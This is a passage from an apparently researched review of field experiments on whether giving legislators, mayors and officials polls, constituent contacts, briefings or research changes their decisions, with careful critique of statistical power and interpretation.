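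The results of the New Mexico and dashboard experiments conflict less than they seem to. Butler and Nickerson gave legislators constituents' opinions on proposals before them in that session, while the dashboard gave a general picture of what constituents thought. A legislator about to vote on a tax or spending proposal can use a poll figure immediately and may forget it after the vote, so a poll could change her vote without making her better at estimating public opinion in a later survey. The experiments also measured different steps between receiving information and making a decision. Kalla and Porter found failures in getting legislators to take in the information and revise their beliefs, whereas Butler and Nickerson recorded the final votes and have to infer that beliefs changed first.

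If this explanation is right, a poll meant to influence a vote should arrive shortly before it, ask about the exact proposal, and show the result where the legislator will see it without clicking. An experiment could test the effect of timing by sending the same district result to some legislators a week before a vote and to others six months earlier. Neither of the experiments discussed here made that comparison.

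### Vietnamese delegates and the decision to speak

Legislators in a competitive democracy have an obvious reason to care if their district opposes a bill. It is less clear that a poll would matter to delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, who serve in a state with a single legal party. In *Testing legislator responsiveness to citizens and firms in single-party regimes*, Todd, Malesky and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned delegates to receive the opinions of citizens in their province, the preferences of local firms, or only information on the Communist Party's objectives.

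According to J-PAL's *Testing Legislator Responsiveness to Citizens and Firms in the Vietnamese National Assembly*, the experiment included 470 delegates and concerned a proposed education law, which the assembly debated in May 2018. The law covered everything from preschool to vocational training, so it affected businesses as well as families.

Individual votes in the assembly are not public, so the researchers measured other outcomes. They used a survey by the assembly's library about how well prepared delegates were for the debate, recorded whether delegates spoke in group caucuses, question sessions and floor debates, and analysed what they said. Todd and colleagues found consistent evidence that delegates who had received citizens' opinions prepared more and were more likely to speak. The evidence on whether their speeches reflected those opinions was mixed. Delegates who received firms'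 preferences did not respond in the same way.

Preparing and speaking are further from a decision than voting is. A poll might prompt a delegate to speak just by giving them something to talk about. If the content of the speech does not clearly follow the poll, the delegate has become more active but not necessarily more representative. The difference between the citizen and firm groups is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the firms' preferences would also have given delegates something to talk about.

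The design dealt with spillover more directly than the one in New Mexico. In an earlier version of the paper, Malesky, Todd and colleagues (2019) explain that they used a saturation design, giving information to different shares of the delegates in different provinces. For example, two of the ten delegates in one province might receive a poll, and eight of the ten in another. If the delegates without a poll are more active in the second province, they have probably heard about the poll from colleagues. A researcher can then estimate spillover from a difference that the lottery created, without guessing who is ideologically close to whom.

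A second experiment tested why the delegates responded. In *Can Elections Motivate Responsiveness in a Single-Party Regime?*, Malesky, Todd and Tran (2022) gave delegates infographics on local opinion about amendments to the labour code, based on nationally representative surveys of citizens and firms. One version of the accompanying cover letter reminded delegates that their elections were competitive, and the other reminded them of party leaders' decree that legislative work should reflect constituents' preferences.

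Delegates who learned what citizens wanted were again more likely to speak, both on the floor and in closed caucuses. Malesky and colleagues report that the election reminders accounted for the entire effect, and that reminders of the party's wishes had almost no effect. As in the first experiment, delegates did not respond to firms' preferences.

The information deficit model does not easily explain this result. Both groups of delegates could learn from the same poll, but only those thinking about elections acted on it. Delegates seem to have needed a motive as well as the information. In a US legislature, the next election may supply that motive without any reminder, so a poll alone could be enough. But the Vietnamese result suggests that a legislator who feels safe, or who expects voters never to notice, may read an accurate poll without acting on it.

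### Calls and emails from constituents

Legislators learn about opinion in their districts more often from people who write and call than from polls. Daniel Bergan, a communication researcher at Michigan State University, ran two field experiments on whether such contact changes votes. In the first, an email campaign about an upcoming bill targeted randomly selected state legislators in New Hampshire. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (a movement to do good as cost-effectively as possible), reports that targeted legislators received an average of about three emails and that the campaign raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points.

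The post suggests that three emails could have such a large effect because each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people and probably receives very little mail. Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work?* (2009) reproduces Bergan's conclusion that email campaigns have a substantial effect. He added that 28% of the US public said they had contacted an elected official in the previous five years, so the experiment concerned a fairly common activity. However, it covered only one bill in one state, and small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the true effect.

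The Michigan experiment is better documented. In 2011, a coalition led by the School-Community Health Alliance of Michigan was campaigning for a law requiring every public school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomized the campaign's calls to legislators. They first grouped legislators by party, chamber, education committee membership, the Republican share of the vote at the previous election, whether they had sponsored the anti-bullying bills then under consideration, and how they had voted on such a bill in the previous session. Within these groups, they randomly assigned legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls.

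A consulting firm telephoned people in the selected districts over two weeks. The caller described the bill and the death of Matt Epling, a teenager who had killed himself after older students assaulted him, and asked whether the person would urge their legislator to vote yes. If the person agreed, the caller immediately connected them to the legislator's office. Under the script, constituents were to give their name and say that they supported the bill. The legislators' offices therefore heard from real constituents, but a campaign had recruited them and given them only one side of the argument.

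Assigning legislators to receive calls raised their probability of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. The estimate is uncertain because the legislature had only 148 members, but grouping similar legislators before randomly assigning them made the comparison fairer than simple randomization would have. The coalition did little other campaigning on the bill that might have complicated the result.

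More calls did not have a larger effect. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely on most issues that even a handful of calls is enough to have an effect. The group with a target of 65 calls showed a somewhat weaker effect than the others, but the experiment was too small to distinguish between them. No legislator was assigned just one or two calls, so the experiment can't show how few would have been enough.

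Bergan cautions that the bill received little media attention and that the parties had not taken clear positions on it, although some Republicans opposed it because they saw it as a way to promote gay rights. He expects calls to have less effect on prominent and polarised issues. Calls may also have less effect in national politics. *Writing Your Representatives* cites a figure of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for the typical member of Congress in 2013, and 22 extra calls would be hard to notice among so many.

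The post nevertheless tries to estimate what these experiments imply for campaigns. It combines the two effects, reduced somewhat to be conservative, with voting records that show how often a small shift would have changed an outcome. It estimates that changing one outcome in the Michigan legislature takes about 17,000 messages, with a 90% range from 6,200 to 130,000. At that rate, a campaign of 170 messages would have about a 1% chance of changing whether a bill passes.

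The estimate for Congress, 2.2 million messages, has much weaker support. The author multiplied the Michigan figure to reflect the larger population and doubled it because Congress attracts more attention, but no experiment in Congress supports either adjustment. Even the Michigan estimate depends on the bills in the two experiments being typical.

### Whether contact informs or threatens

In the deficit model, calls change votes by giving the legislator information she lacked. She learns very little about the bill from them, since the Michigan callers only had to give their names and urge support. She may learn what the district thinks, or that some people care enough about the issue to call. She may also come to expect that these people will remember how she votes. All three explanations predict that calls will increase support.

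The calls were nearly worthless as evidence of what a district thought. Michigan had about 10 million people and 110 House districts, or roughly 90,000 people in each. Even 65 callers would be fewer than one in a thousand residents, and the firm connected only those who agreed to support the bill. It could have found 22 such people in a district where 60% opposed the bill. A legislator there who treated the calls as a sample of opinion would have judged the district less accurately, and might have voted against the majority while trying to follow it. Bergan and Cole acknowledge that the people who contact legislators are not representative of constituents as a whole.

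The calls were better evidence that somebody cared. A legislator who had expected no interest in school bullying could reasonably conclude from a few calls that the issue was worth attention. But she probably didn't know a campaign had arranged them, and 22 solicited calls are weaker evidence of public concern than 22 unsolicited ones.

If calls work as a threat, they should have more effect on legislators who are vulnerable at the next election. Bergan and Cole did not detect a larger response among legislators in competitive districts, or a smaller one among those whom term limits barred from seeking re-election. This is very weak evidence against the threat explanation, because the test had little statistical power. If the 12-point effect was only just statistically significant, its standard error was about 6 points. The standard error for a difference in effects between two halves of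 the legislature would be twice that, so the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 34 points or more.

Bergan and Cole made ten such comparisons. The effect appeared to differ for Republicans, but this difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Calls from constituents are a more promising way to persuade legislators than calls from an interest group's staff. Camp and colleagues summarise a 2020 experiment by Yan, in which a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's legislation. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them. Staff can describe a bill at least as well as constituents can, so if only constituents' calls work, legislators are probably responding to something about the callers rather than to facts about the bill.

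Constituents might influence a legislator because they reveal local opinion or because they can vote in the next election. An employee of the group can't do either, at least not as credibly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary what the legislator learns about local opinion independently of her risk of losing votes.

Researchers could tell every legislator that they had polled the district about a bill, but send the results to only half. Both groups would know that someone was interested in the vote, so any difference between them would have to come from the results. A fuller design would also tell a random half of each group that a local newspaper planned to print the poll next to the legislator's vote. Suppose the shares of votes that matched district opinion were as follows.

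| | No plan to publish | Plan to publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No poll results | 50% | 52% |
| Poll results | 55% | 75% |

In this invented case, the results alone raise the share by 5 points and the prospect of publicity alone by 2, but together they raise it by 25. This would mean that legislators had lacked both the information and a strong enough reason to use it. If the results had the same effect with or without publicity, the deficit model would have more support. The second Vietnamese experiment had a similar design, because it varied the reminder that accompanied the poll, and its result looks more like the pattern in the table.

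A single legislature would be too small for such a test. With 100 legislators, each of the four groups would have 25 members, and the standard error for a comparison of two groups would be about 14 percentage points. Researchers would need to repeat the test over several bills or in several states. They would also need to make sure the newspaper would publish, since legislators who discovered a bluff would be less likely to believe the next poll.

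### When messages cost almost nothing

A constituent's letter used to be evidence of concern partly because it took effort to write. Email reduced that effort, and language models have almost eliminated it. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent US state legislators advocacy emails written either by students or by GPT-3, a language model far weaker than current ones. Legislators' offices replied to the AI-written emails only slightly less often than to the students' emails.

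The result dates from a time when few legislators would have suspected that a machine had written to them. It also concerns replies rather than votes. When Camp and colleagues' lobbyist emailed legislators about student aid, several offices sent form letters thanking the sender for "sharing your views" and praising education without taking a position on the programme. An office can send such a reply without anyone considering the message, so equal reply rates do not mean that AI-written letters are equally persuasive.

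Legislators may no longer treat a large number of messages as a sign of strong public feeling. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* argues that when an additional email costs almost nothing, the number of messages no longer shows how much people care, so legislators have to rely on whether they trust the source. In a survey of state legislators, receiving more messages had no effect on their responses to prominent issues and a negative effect on their responses to less prominent ones.

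The survey recorded what legislators said they would do, so it is weaker evidence than the votes in Michigan, but the two results are compatible. In Michigan, some contact had an effect but more calls did not increase it, and the callers spoke to the office and gave their names. An office can ask a caller where she lives and what worries her about the bill, which is harder to do with 500 emails, whether people or software wrote them.

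Congressional staff have also reported giving more weight to contact that takes effort. In a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, which *Writing Your Representatives* cites, senior staff rated visits in person above individual messages, and individual messages above form letters. Staff have an incentive to flatter constituents, so their ranking may not match what influences their bosses. The survey also predates letters that a language model can tailor to each recipient, which look like individual messages but take no more effort than form letters. If staff cannot distinguish these letters from individual messages, they may begin to discount all written messages, including those that constituents wrote themselves.

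## Policy research given to legislators, and who delivers it

A legislator who gives little weight to her mail might still listen to someone who can explain what a bill would change and cost. Researchers have tested this with briefings from legislative staff, lobbyists and university scientists. The results range from no effect to a large rise in support. The researchers often attribute the difference to who delivered the information, though chance could explain more of it than their summaries suggest.

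### Briefings from a caucus staffer

The legislators Zelizer briefed on veterans' bills probably lacked information beforehand. The legislature had abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs some years earlier. In the first assembly without it, the median House member cosponsored 4.7% of veterans' bills, down from 12.5%, with no matching drop for other bills. Zelizer takes this as a sign that members had relied on the committee for the information they needed before cosponsoring a bill. Veterans' groups did not replace the committee as a source, since none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented them.

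Each briefing was a one-on-one conversation guided by a one-page report. One report covered a bill on scholarships for university students training as military officers. According to the report, the scholarships ended after a set number of credit hours, the military courses counted towards this limit, and the bill would exempt them at a cost of more than $200,000 a year. Zelizer briefed 74 of the 76 legislators in person over three weeks.

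Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills selected for their briefings and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points, or more than 60%. Adjusting for each bill's popularity and each legislator's habits reduces the difference to 5.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 8.4. The 304 planned briefings were followed by 41 signatures, about 16 more than the 8.1% rate would have produced, or an average of about one extra cosponsor for each of the 16 bills.

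The briefings might have worked only by reminding legislators that the bills existed. Zelizer reasoned that every legislator notices a bill that reaches the floor, so a reminder should have less effect on those bills. The estimated effect was 5.8 points for bills that reached the floor and 5.2 for the rest, but the true difference could plausibly be as large as 7 or 8 points in either direction, so the test rules out little. The critical briefing on the flawed bill is stronger evidence against the reminder explanation, because it lowered support when a reminder should have raised it, but it concerned only one bill.

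The briefings seem to have worked best on legislators who already tended to agree with a bill's sponsor. Zelizer measured agreement by the share of the sponsor's other bills that the legislator had signed. Where the share was low, briefings made little difference. At the average share, 17%, briefed legislators were about twice as likely to sign as those who weren't briefed (10.7% vs. 5.1%). In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), Zelizer concludes that the information "caused polarization", because it persuaded likely supporters but had little effect on likely opponents.

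This conclusion is less secure than the average effect. The pattern was statistically significant when Zelizer used signatures from the same session, which the briefings could have influenced, but not when he used signatures from the previous session, which meant excluding first-term members. The pattern could also appear even if all legislators learned the same amount. If a briefing makes everyone slightly more favourable, only those who were already close to signing will sign.

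In Zelizer's experiment with first-term legislators, discussing a bill in their bipartisan caucus, by contrast, raised cosponsorship most among legislators outside the sponsor's party. Legislators usually cosponsored fewer of the other party's bills, even when the sponsor's voting record was as close to their own as a party colleague's. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap. The result is tentative because it rests on only 25 bills. Hearing a sponsor answer questions may reassure members of the other party in a way that a page of facts does not.

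### How one legislator's position affects another's

Interview studies from the 1970s and 1980s found that legislators attributed between 40% and 75% of their votes partly to cues from colleagues. A cue can be advice or the sight of a trusted colleague's name on a bill. The effect of cues is hard to measure because legislators take them from people who would probably have agreed with them anyway. Zelizer, in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?*, got around this by using the lottery for briefings. Although legislators chose their officemates, the lottery determined which bills those officemates were briefed on.

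Briefing a legislator's officemate had about 80% as large an effect on the legislator as briefing the legislator directly (3.5 points compared with 4.5). Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, describes this as eight officemates won over for every ten legislators whom a report convinces directly. That wording makes the ratio sound much more certain than it is, because given the standard errors of the two estimates, the true figure could be anywhere from none to more than fifteen for every ten.

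The evidence for cue-taking also comes almost entirely from the second year. The estimated effect of an officemate's briefing was 0.0 points in the first year (standard error 1.9) and 6.4 points in the second (standard error 3.0), according to the supplementary materials to *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2018). A second-year rule against briefing two officemates on the same bill made the later estimate more precise than it would otherwise have been, but it doesn't explain why the effect was so much larger.

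If legislators take cues, they seem to wait until they need them. Sessions lasted about 14 weeks, with the briefings between weeks 5 and 8. Briefed legislators began to cosponsor more bills around weeks 8 and 9, and their officemates followed around week 10 or 12. Legislators have little reason to ask a colleague about a bill that will never get a vote, and an officemate's briefing raised cosponsorship by 8.6 points for bills that reached the floor but by only 0.3 points for bills that died in committee.

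When both officemates received a briefing on the same bill, cosponsorship rose by 11.8 points, more than the 8.0-point sum of the two separate effects. By these estimates, 100 briefings given to one member of each pair would produce 8 extra signatures, counting both officemates, while 100 briefings given to both members of 50 pairs would produce about 12. The difference is only barely significant, so it justifies testing paired briefings but not planning around them.

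### Four experiments with lobbyists

Camp and colleagues tested whether technical information also increases legislators' support when it comes from lobbyists. They ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states, and none showed a significant increase. The first experiment also included briefings by the caucus staffer from Zelizer's earlier study.

| Experiment | Messenger and medium | Outcome | Comparison group | Offered research | Adjusted effect in points (standard error) |
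| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016, 81 legislators, 16 veterans' bills | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (2.1) |
| The same experiment | Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (3.1) |
| May 2016, 210 legislators, 2 education budget items | College's lobbyist, two emails | Tweets | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (1.4) |
| January 2017, 206 legislators, the same 2 items | Same lobbyist, email and post | Tweets | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (1.7) |
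| March 2018, 196 legislators, 1 student aid programme | Trade association's president, email | Tweets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 (0.0) |

The messengers already had ties to legislators. The citizen advocate was a disabled veteran who had interned in the legislature, still attended the veterans' caucus, and interviewed legislators on a public access television show. The college's lobbyist and the association's president were in regular contact with legislators.

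The results of the tweet experiments depend on very few tweets. The percentages for the two experiments with the college's lobbyist correspond to about 21 supportive tweets in total, 8 of them about items on which the legislator had received the research page. The confidence intervals, from about −4 to +1 and −4 to +2 percentage points, rule out large effects, though such intervals are only approximate when so few legislators tweet support. Camp and colleagues also tested whether repeated lobbying helped. Legislators who had received the page in both years tweeted support 1.2% of the time (one tweet), compared with 2.4% (two tweets) for those who had received it in neither year.

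The standard error in the last experiment is zero because nobody in either group tweeted, which left no variation in the data, and not because the result is precise. With no tweets from the 96 legislators contacted, the true rate of tweeting after such an email could still have been as high as 3%.

Legislators can also support a budget item without tweeting about it. One of them answered the lobbyist, "I am on board and talking to our Higher Ed Chair." Speaking privately to the chair of the higher education committee might help a programme more than a tweet would, but the study would not have counted it. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbying may influence legislators behind the scenes. To defend using tweets as a measure, they cite research showing that more than three-quarters of state legislators had accounts and that 70% of their tweets discussed policy. Their partner at the college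 also said that a supportive tweet would be a "big win" he would show his superiors.

Camp and colleagues consider several other reasons for the null results, but argue that none is likely to explain all four. Busy legislators may have missed the emails, though some offices replied. In the last experiment, dozens of colleges were lobbying for the same programme, so one more email may have added nothing. Most of the bills and budget items were too close to final for expertise to shape them. An appeal might have revealed that the lobbyist was worried about a programme's chances. More generally, legislators hear from so many people that they have to ignore most appeals.

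### Whether the staffer did better than the advocate

Camp and colleagues conclude that the same information influenced legislators when a legislative staffer provided it. The first experiment was well designed to test this, because a lottery decided whether the staffer, the advocate or neither would brief each legislator, and on which bills. The staffer met 25 of the 29 legislators assigned to him and the advocate met 22 of his 24, so missed meetings can't explain the difference between them.

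In the raw figures, legislators signed 26.7% of the bills assigned to the staffer's briefings and 16.3% of those in the comparison group. But the lottery had happened to give the staffer a disproportionate share of two bills that were popular anyway.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that without any briefings, legislators sign two popular bills 60% of the time and the other 14 bills 10% of the time. The popular bills should make up one-eighth of the briefings, which gives an expected signing rate of about 16%. If they happen to make up a quarter, the expected rate is

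0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 10 = 22.5%.

A completely useless briefing would then appear to raise support by about 6 points.

After Camp and colleagues adjusted for the bills, the staffer's estimated effect fell to 4.0 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +10, so this experiment alone does not establish that his briefings worked. Testing whether the messenger mattered requires comparing the staffer with the advocate. Their estimates differ by 5.2 points, with a standard error of about 3.7, so chance could also account for this difference.

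Camp and colleagues point out that the staffer's estimate is close to the one from the previous year, which makes it more likely that the staffer's briefings had a real effect. Pooling the two years gives an estimate of about 4.8 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The gap between the staffer's and the advocate's estimates is then about 6 points and just statistically significant. But this comparison mixes two years and two sets of bills, and nobody randomized the choice between the staffer and the advocate in the first year.

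The supplementary figures make the contrast less clear. Among legislators with officemates, a direct briefing from the advocate raised cosponsorship by an estimated 0.7 points, while a briefing he gave to an officemate raised it by 4.4. It would be strange if he persuaded the officemates of the legislators he briefed but not those legislators themselves. Both estimates have standard errors of 3 points or more, so the most likely explanation is noise. Noise could equally have produced the gap between the advocate and the staffer.

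The experiment compared one staffer with one advocate, so even a clear difference between them would not have shown whether their roles or their individual abilities mattered. The staffer was Zelizer himself, a doctoral student writing about legislatures, and he may have explained bills better than the advocate did. To learn whether legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than advocates, researchers would need several of each.

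### Lobbying over a meal

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) worked with a California lobbying firm to test whether the location of a meeting affects how legislators respond to lobbying. They randomly assigned the state's legislators to three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in their Capitol offices and another to meet at a local restaurant, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or an aide to support a state policy and post that support on social media.

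*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, an article the researchers wrote for Good Authority, reports that legislators reached in social settings supported the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those lobbied in their offices or not contacted. Camp and colleagues report an effect of 12 points, and only for meetings over dinner. The smaller figure presumably averages over everyone invited, including those who declined. If so, it is a better guide to what a lobbyist gains by sending invitations. California has 120 legislators, so each of the three groups had about 40, and 12 points is about five people. In an experiment this small, a significant result probably overstates the true effect.

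The experiment shows that lobbying can change what legislators post on social media, which makes the null results for tweets in the other state harder to dismiss. But the college's lobbyist had asked everyone for a tweet, so that comparison isolates the effect of the research page, while the uncontacted Californians received no request. A California legislator who posted after dinner may have responded to the request rather than to anything she learned about the policy.

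The comparison between the restaurant and the office is more informative, since both groups received the same request. The researchers suggest that people at a restaurant face fewer interruptions, are in a better mood and have more time to develop personal ties. Giving up an evening may also show that the lobbyist considers the issue important. A meal could also create a sense of obligation, which would make it closer to pressure than to information. The social meetings were least effective with legislators whose ideology was far from the interest group's.

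### Matching researchers with congressional offices

A team at Pennsylvania State University developed the Research-to-Policy Collaboration to connect researchers with policymakers, and tested it in the US Congress in 2019. The program starts by asking legislators what they want to know. Crowley, Scott and colleagues describe a trial of 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, focused on policy for children and families, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*.

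The team worked through seven steps:

1. Staff from the project interviewed congressional aides about their office's goals for the session.
2. The project recruited researchers with relevant expertise.
3. It trained them in how Congress works, how to present research and what the lobbying rules allow.
4. A second interview with the office identified immediate needs, such as evidence for a bill it was drafting.
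5. The project matched researchers to the office and arranged a meeting.
6. The participants agreed on tasks, deadlines and who would do the work.
7. The researchers continued to help, for instance by writing a brief, organising an event or commenting on legislative language.

Offices in the comparison group received publicly available research resources, and researchers in the comparison group received conventional training materials. Offices seem to want help with evidence. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests for evidence in an earlier pilot.

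In the first six months, the offices in the trial introduced 405 bills on children and families. The project's offices were no more likely than the others to introduce such a bill, but they were more likely to introduce one that contained research language, by 23.3% according to the manuscript. Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), by one of the trial's designers, reports this as 23% more bills that refer to research. That is a different claim, because the manuscript's figure is based on whether an office introduced at least one such bill, not on how many it introduced.

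The manuscript does not specify whether 23.3% is a difference in percentage points or a relative increase. Overall, 65% of offices introduced at least one bill with research language. If the figure is in percentage points, the shares in the two groups were roughly 77% and 54%, and with about 46 offices in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. If it is a relative increase, the shares were roughly 72% and 58%, and a simple comparison would not be statistically significant. Percentage points seem more likely because *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the difference significant. Even then, the true difference could plausibly be from about 4 to 43 points.

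The offices in the trial had agreed to take part, which suggests they already had some interest in research. The effect on researchers arose partly because those in the comparison group had less contact with policymakers as the trial went on, while those in the project maintained theirs.

### Citing evidence and deciding by it

A bill can cite research that had no influence on what the bill does. For example, an office that already plans to spend $50 million on home visits to new parents might meet a researcher and then add only a sentence saying that studies support such visits. The trial would count this as use of research. It would not count an office that quietly dropped a bill after learning that its favourite programme didn't work, even though the evidence had changed a decision.

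Crowley and colleagues used broad coding rules that counted references to evidence, results of statistical analyses and calls for new studies. A bill that orders an agency to study a problem may reflect respect for research or a wish to postpone a decision. Offices could also ask researchers to supply legislative language, so researchers may have written some of the language that the trial counted.

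Estimates of how many bills use research language also depend on the definition and the topic. Issues in Science and Technology puts the share at 70% in 2017, but only 108 of the trial's 405 bills (27%) were counted as using it. The trial's team acknowledges in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence* (Long, Green and colleagues) that such measures are new and depend heavily on context.

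A survey asked staff more directly how they valued research. Staff in the project's offices valued research as a way to understand issues 7% more than the comparison group did, but they did not value it more for informing policy directly or for defending or opposing existing proposals. The 7% difference had a p-value of 0.04, which would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three outcomes. The survey therefore gives little support to the idea that the project made offices more inclined to base decisions on evidence, though an attitude survey could miss a change in practice.

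As another reason to care about the wording of bills, the project's developers cite a review of 30 years of federal legislation on behavioural health, which found that bills that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. This correlation does not show that adding a citation to a weak bill would help it pass. Long bills have more room for words such as "evidence-based", and sponsors with expert staff are probably better at both citing studies and passing bills.

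The trial still measured more than a click or a survey answer, because introducing a bill is an official act. Its wording can matter later, for example if it requires an agency to fund only programmes with good evaluations. Comparing drafts from before and after the meetings would show whether researchers changed such provisions or only the justification for them.

### Why the source might matter

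Credibility is the explanation that Camp and colleagues favour. A favourable report is informative only if the messenger would have said something different about a bad bill. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good. A staffer would report favourably on 90% of good bills and 30% of bad ones, so after a favourable report the chance is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 75%.

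If a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good, praise from a lobbyist who would praise every good bill and 90% of bad ones raises that estimate only to 53%. A sensible legislator would largely ignore the praise, even if it was accurate for this bill.

This reasoning applies better to some facts than to others. An aide can look up which section of the code a programme falls under, so it shouldn't matter who mentions it. The college's claim that its grants helped create 10,000 jobs is much harder to check. If credibility is the explanation, the messenger should matter most for claims that are hard to check, and researchers could test this by varying both the claims and the messenger.

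A good relationship was not enough to make a lobbyist persuasive, since all three of Camp and colleagues' lobbyists had strong relationships in the legislature. Relationships may determine whether legislators ask for help. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbying mostly works as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give like-minded legislators the labour and information to pursue goals they already have. This fits well with the congressional trial, where researchers helped offices with their existing priorities, and with the stronger effects of Zelizer's briefings and the California dinners on likely supporters. In this view, a legislator may do more after receiving information without having changed her mind.

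Timing may help explain why the congressional project affected the text of bills. Its researchers could contribute while an office was still drafting, whereas the college's lobbyist wrote about budget items already heading to the floor. Late information can still matter if legislators look for cues as a vote approaches, but by then it can affect only whether they support the bill. Timing can't explain any difference between the staffer and the advocate, because they briefed legislators on the same bills in the same session.

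Meeting legislators in person is a more reliable way to get information to them than email. Zelizer briefed 97% of his legislators in person, whereas fewer than a fifth of offices opened the researchers' mass email on childhood adversity. But the advocate met nearly all of his legislators without detectably changing their positions, and the Californian lobbyist had no success in legislators' offices. None of these experiments had the same person deliver the same research by email to some legislators and in person to others, so they cannot show how much the meeting itself adds.

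Separating these explanations would take a much larger experiment. The comparison between the staffer and the advocate could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take roughly four times as many briefings, given by several staffers and several advocates so that one person's skill at explaining would not determine the result.

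## Research given to mayors and agencies, and why it is or is not adopted

If informing officials changes what governments do, the effect should be easiest to find among mayors and agency heads, because they need agreement from fewer people than legislators do.

### Tax reminders in Brazil

The clearest test is the Brazilian experiment behind the example of the mayor and her tax letters. Hjort and colleagues ran it with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan association of local governments, at its convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending from towns of 5,000 to 100,000 people and invited them, by email and text message, to a session on raising local tax revenue.

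A local instructor spent 30 minutes explaining what an impact evaluation is, showing a template for a reminder letter and reporting the results of several trials. In one trial in Peru, a simple letter raised tax compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time raised it by 20%. The mayors then had 15 minutes for questions and received a printed brief. Although attending meant missing other sessions or time for networking, 37.9% of the invited mayors came, compared with less than 1% of those not invited.

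Interviewers who did not know which group each town was in telephoned the towns 15 to 24 months later and reached at least one official in 81% of them. In the comparison group, 31.7% of officials said their town reminded people to pay taxes. Inviting the mayor raised this share by 4.0 percentage points (standard error 2.1). Across 881 towns, that is about 35 more towns using reminders. The estimated effect where the mayor attended is 10.3 points (standard error 5.3).

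These estimates are of borderline statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of an invitation runs from about −0.1 to +8.1 points. Adjusting for the characteristics of mayors and towns raises the estimate to 4.2 points, which is barely significant. The session probably changed what some towns did, but the effect could be very small or twice as large as the estimate.

The figure for attenders may also be slightly too high. The researchers later emailed the brief to invited mayors who had not come, and if any of them adopted reminders after reading it, the session would look more effective than it was. Few of these mayors clicked the link, so any overestimate is probably small.

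Mayors who had attended might have claimed to use reminders in order to please the interviewer. To check this, Hjort and colleagues also interviewed the officials in charge of tax collection, who had much less reason to exaggerate. Their answers gave an effect of 10.3 points, close to the 11.3 points from the mayors' answers. The researchers could not observe tax compliance, so they do not know whether the reminders brought in more money.

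### What persuaded the mayors

The session might have worked simply by telling mayors that reminders exist. Most comparison towns did not use them, so many mayors may never have considered the idea.

The wording of the reminders is better evidence that the content of the session mattered. The instructor had recommended telling taxpayers that most people pay on time. In the comparison group, only 11.3% of officials said their town did this. Attending the session raised the share by 10.5 percentage points (standard error 3.7), nearly doubling it. A mayor who had learned only that reminders exist would have had little reason to add this message. But the template also included it, so a mayor could have copied it without caring what the trials had found.

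The experiment found no effect on financial incentives for paying on time, but this is only weak evidence that the session did more than draw attention to tax collection. The standard error for that comparison was 5.5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase of 10 points. Reminders may also have displaced some other useful policy. That would reduce the benefit to the town, but the session would still have changed what the town did.

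The officials' beliefs changed as well. The main result the mayors heard was a 12% increase in compliance. Officials in the comparison group gave estimates that differed from this by about 7 percentage points on average, and a mayor's attendance cut the difference by 1.4 points. The improvement was just as large among tax officials, so some mayors probably passed on what they learned, perhaps by handing over the brief.

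This fits the deficit model well, but it doesn't show that the new beliefs caused the new policy. Researchers could test this by giving some mayors only the template and a recommendation to use it, and giving others the trial results as well. If both groups adopted reminders equally often, the mayors would have needed a practical suggestion more than evidence.

### Training and warning flags in Pakistan

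Some officials may have the evidence but not know how to judge it. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen randomly assigned Pakistani officials to training in causal inference, the methods for testing whether one thing causes another. The comparison group studied a self-help book instead. Officials trained in causal inference became willing to pay more for evidence from randomised trials and were about twice as likely to choose a policy that such a trial supported.

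These officials lacked a skill, and the training should help them with many decisions, whereas a brief on tax letters helps with one. But officials also learn from training which answers researchers approve of. If they then choose the policy supported by a trial, that is weaker evidence that the training worked than a change in what their department does months later.

Callen and colleagues, in *Data and Policy Decisions*, studied a more routine use of information in Punjab, Pakistan. Health inspectors there used a smartphone app to report on rural clinics, and senior officials saw the reports on an online dashboard. The dashboard flagged a clinic in red if staff absences reached a threshold the researchers set. Flagging a clinic raised doctors' later attendance by about 75%.

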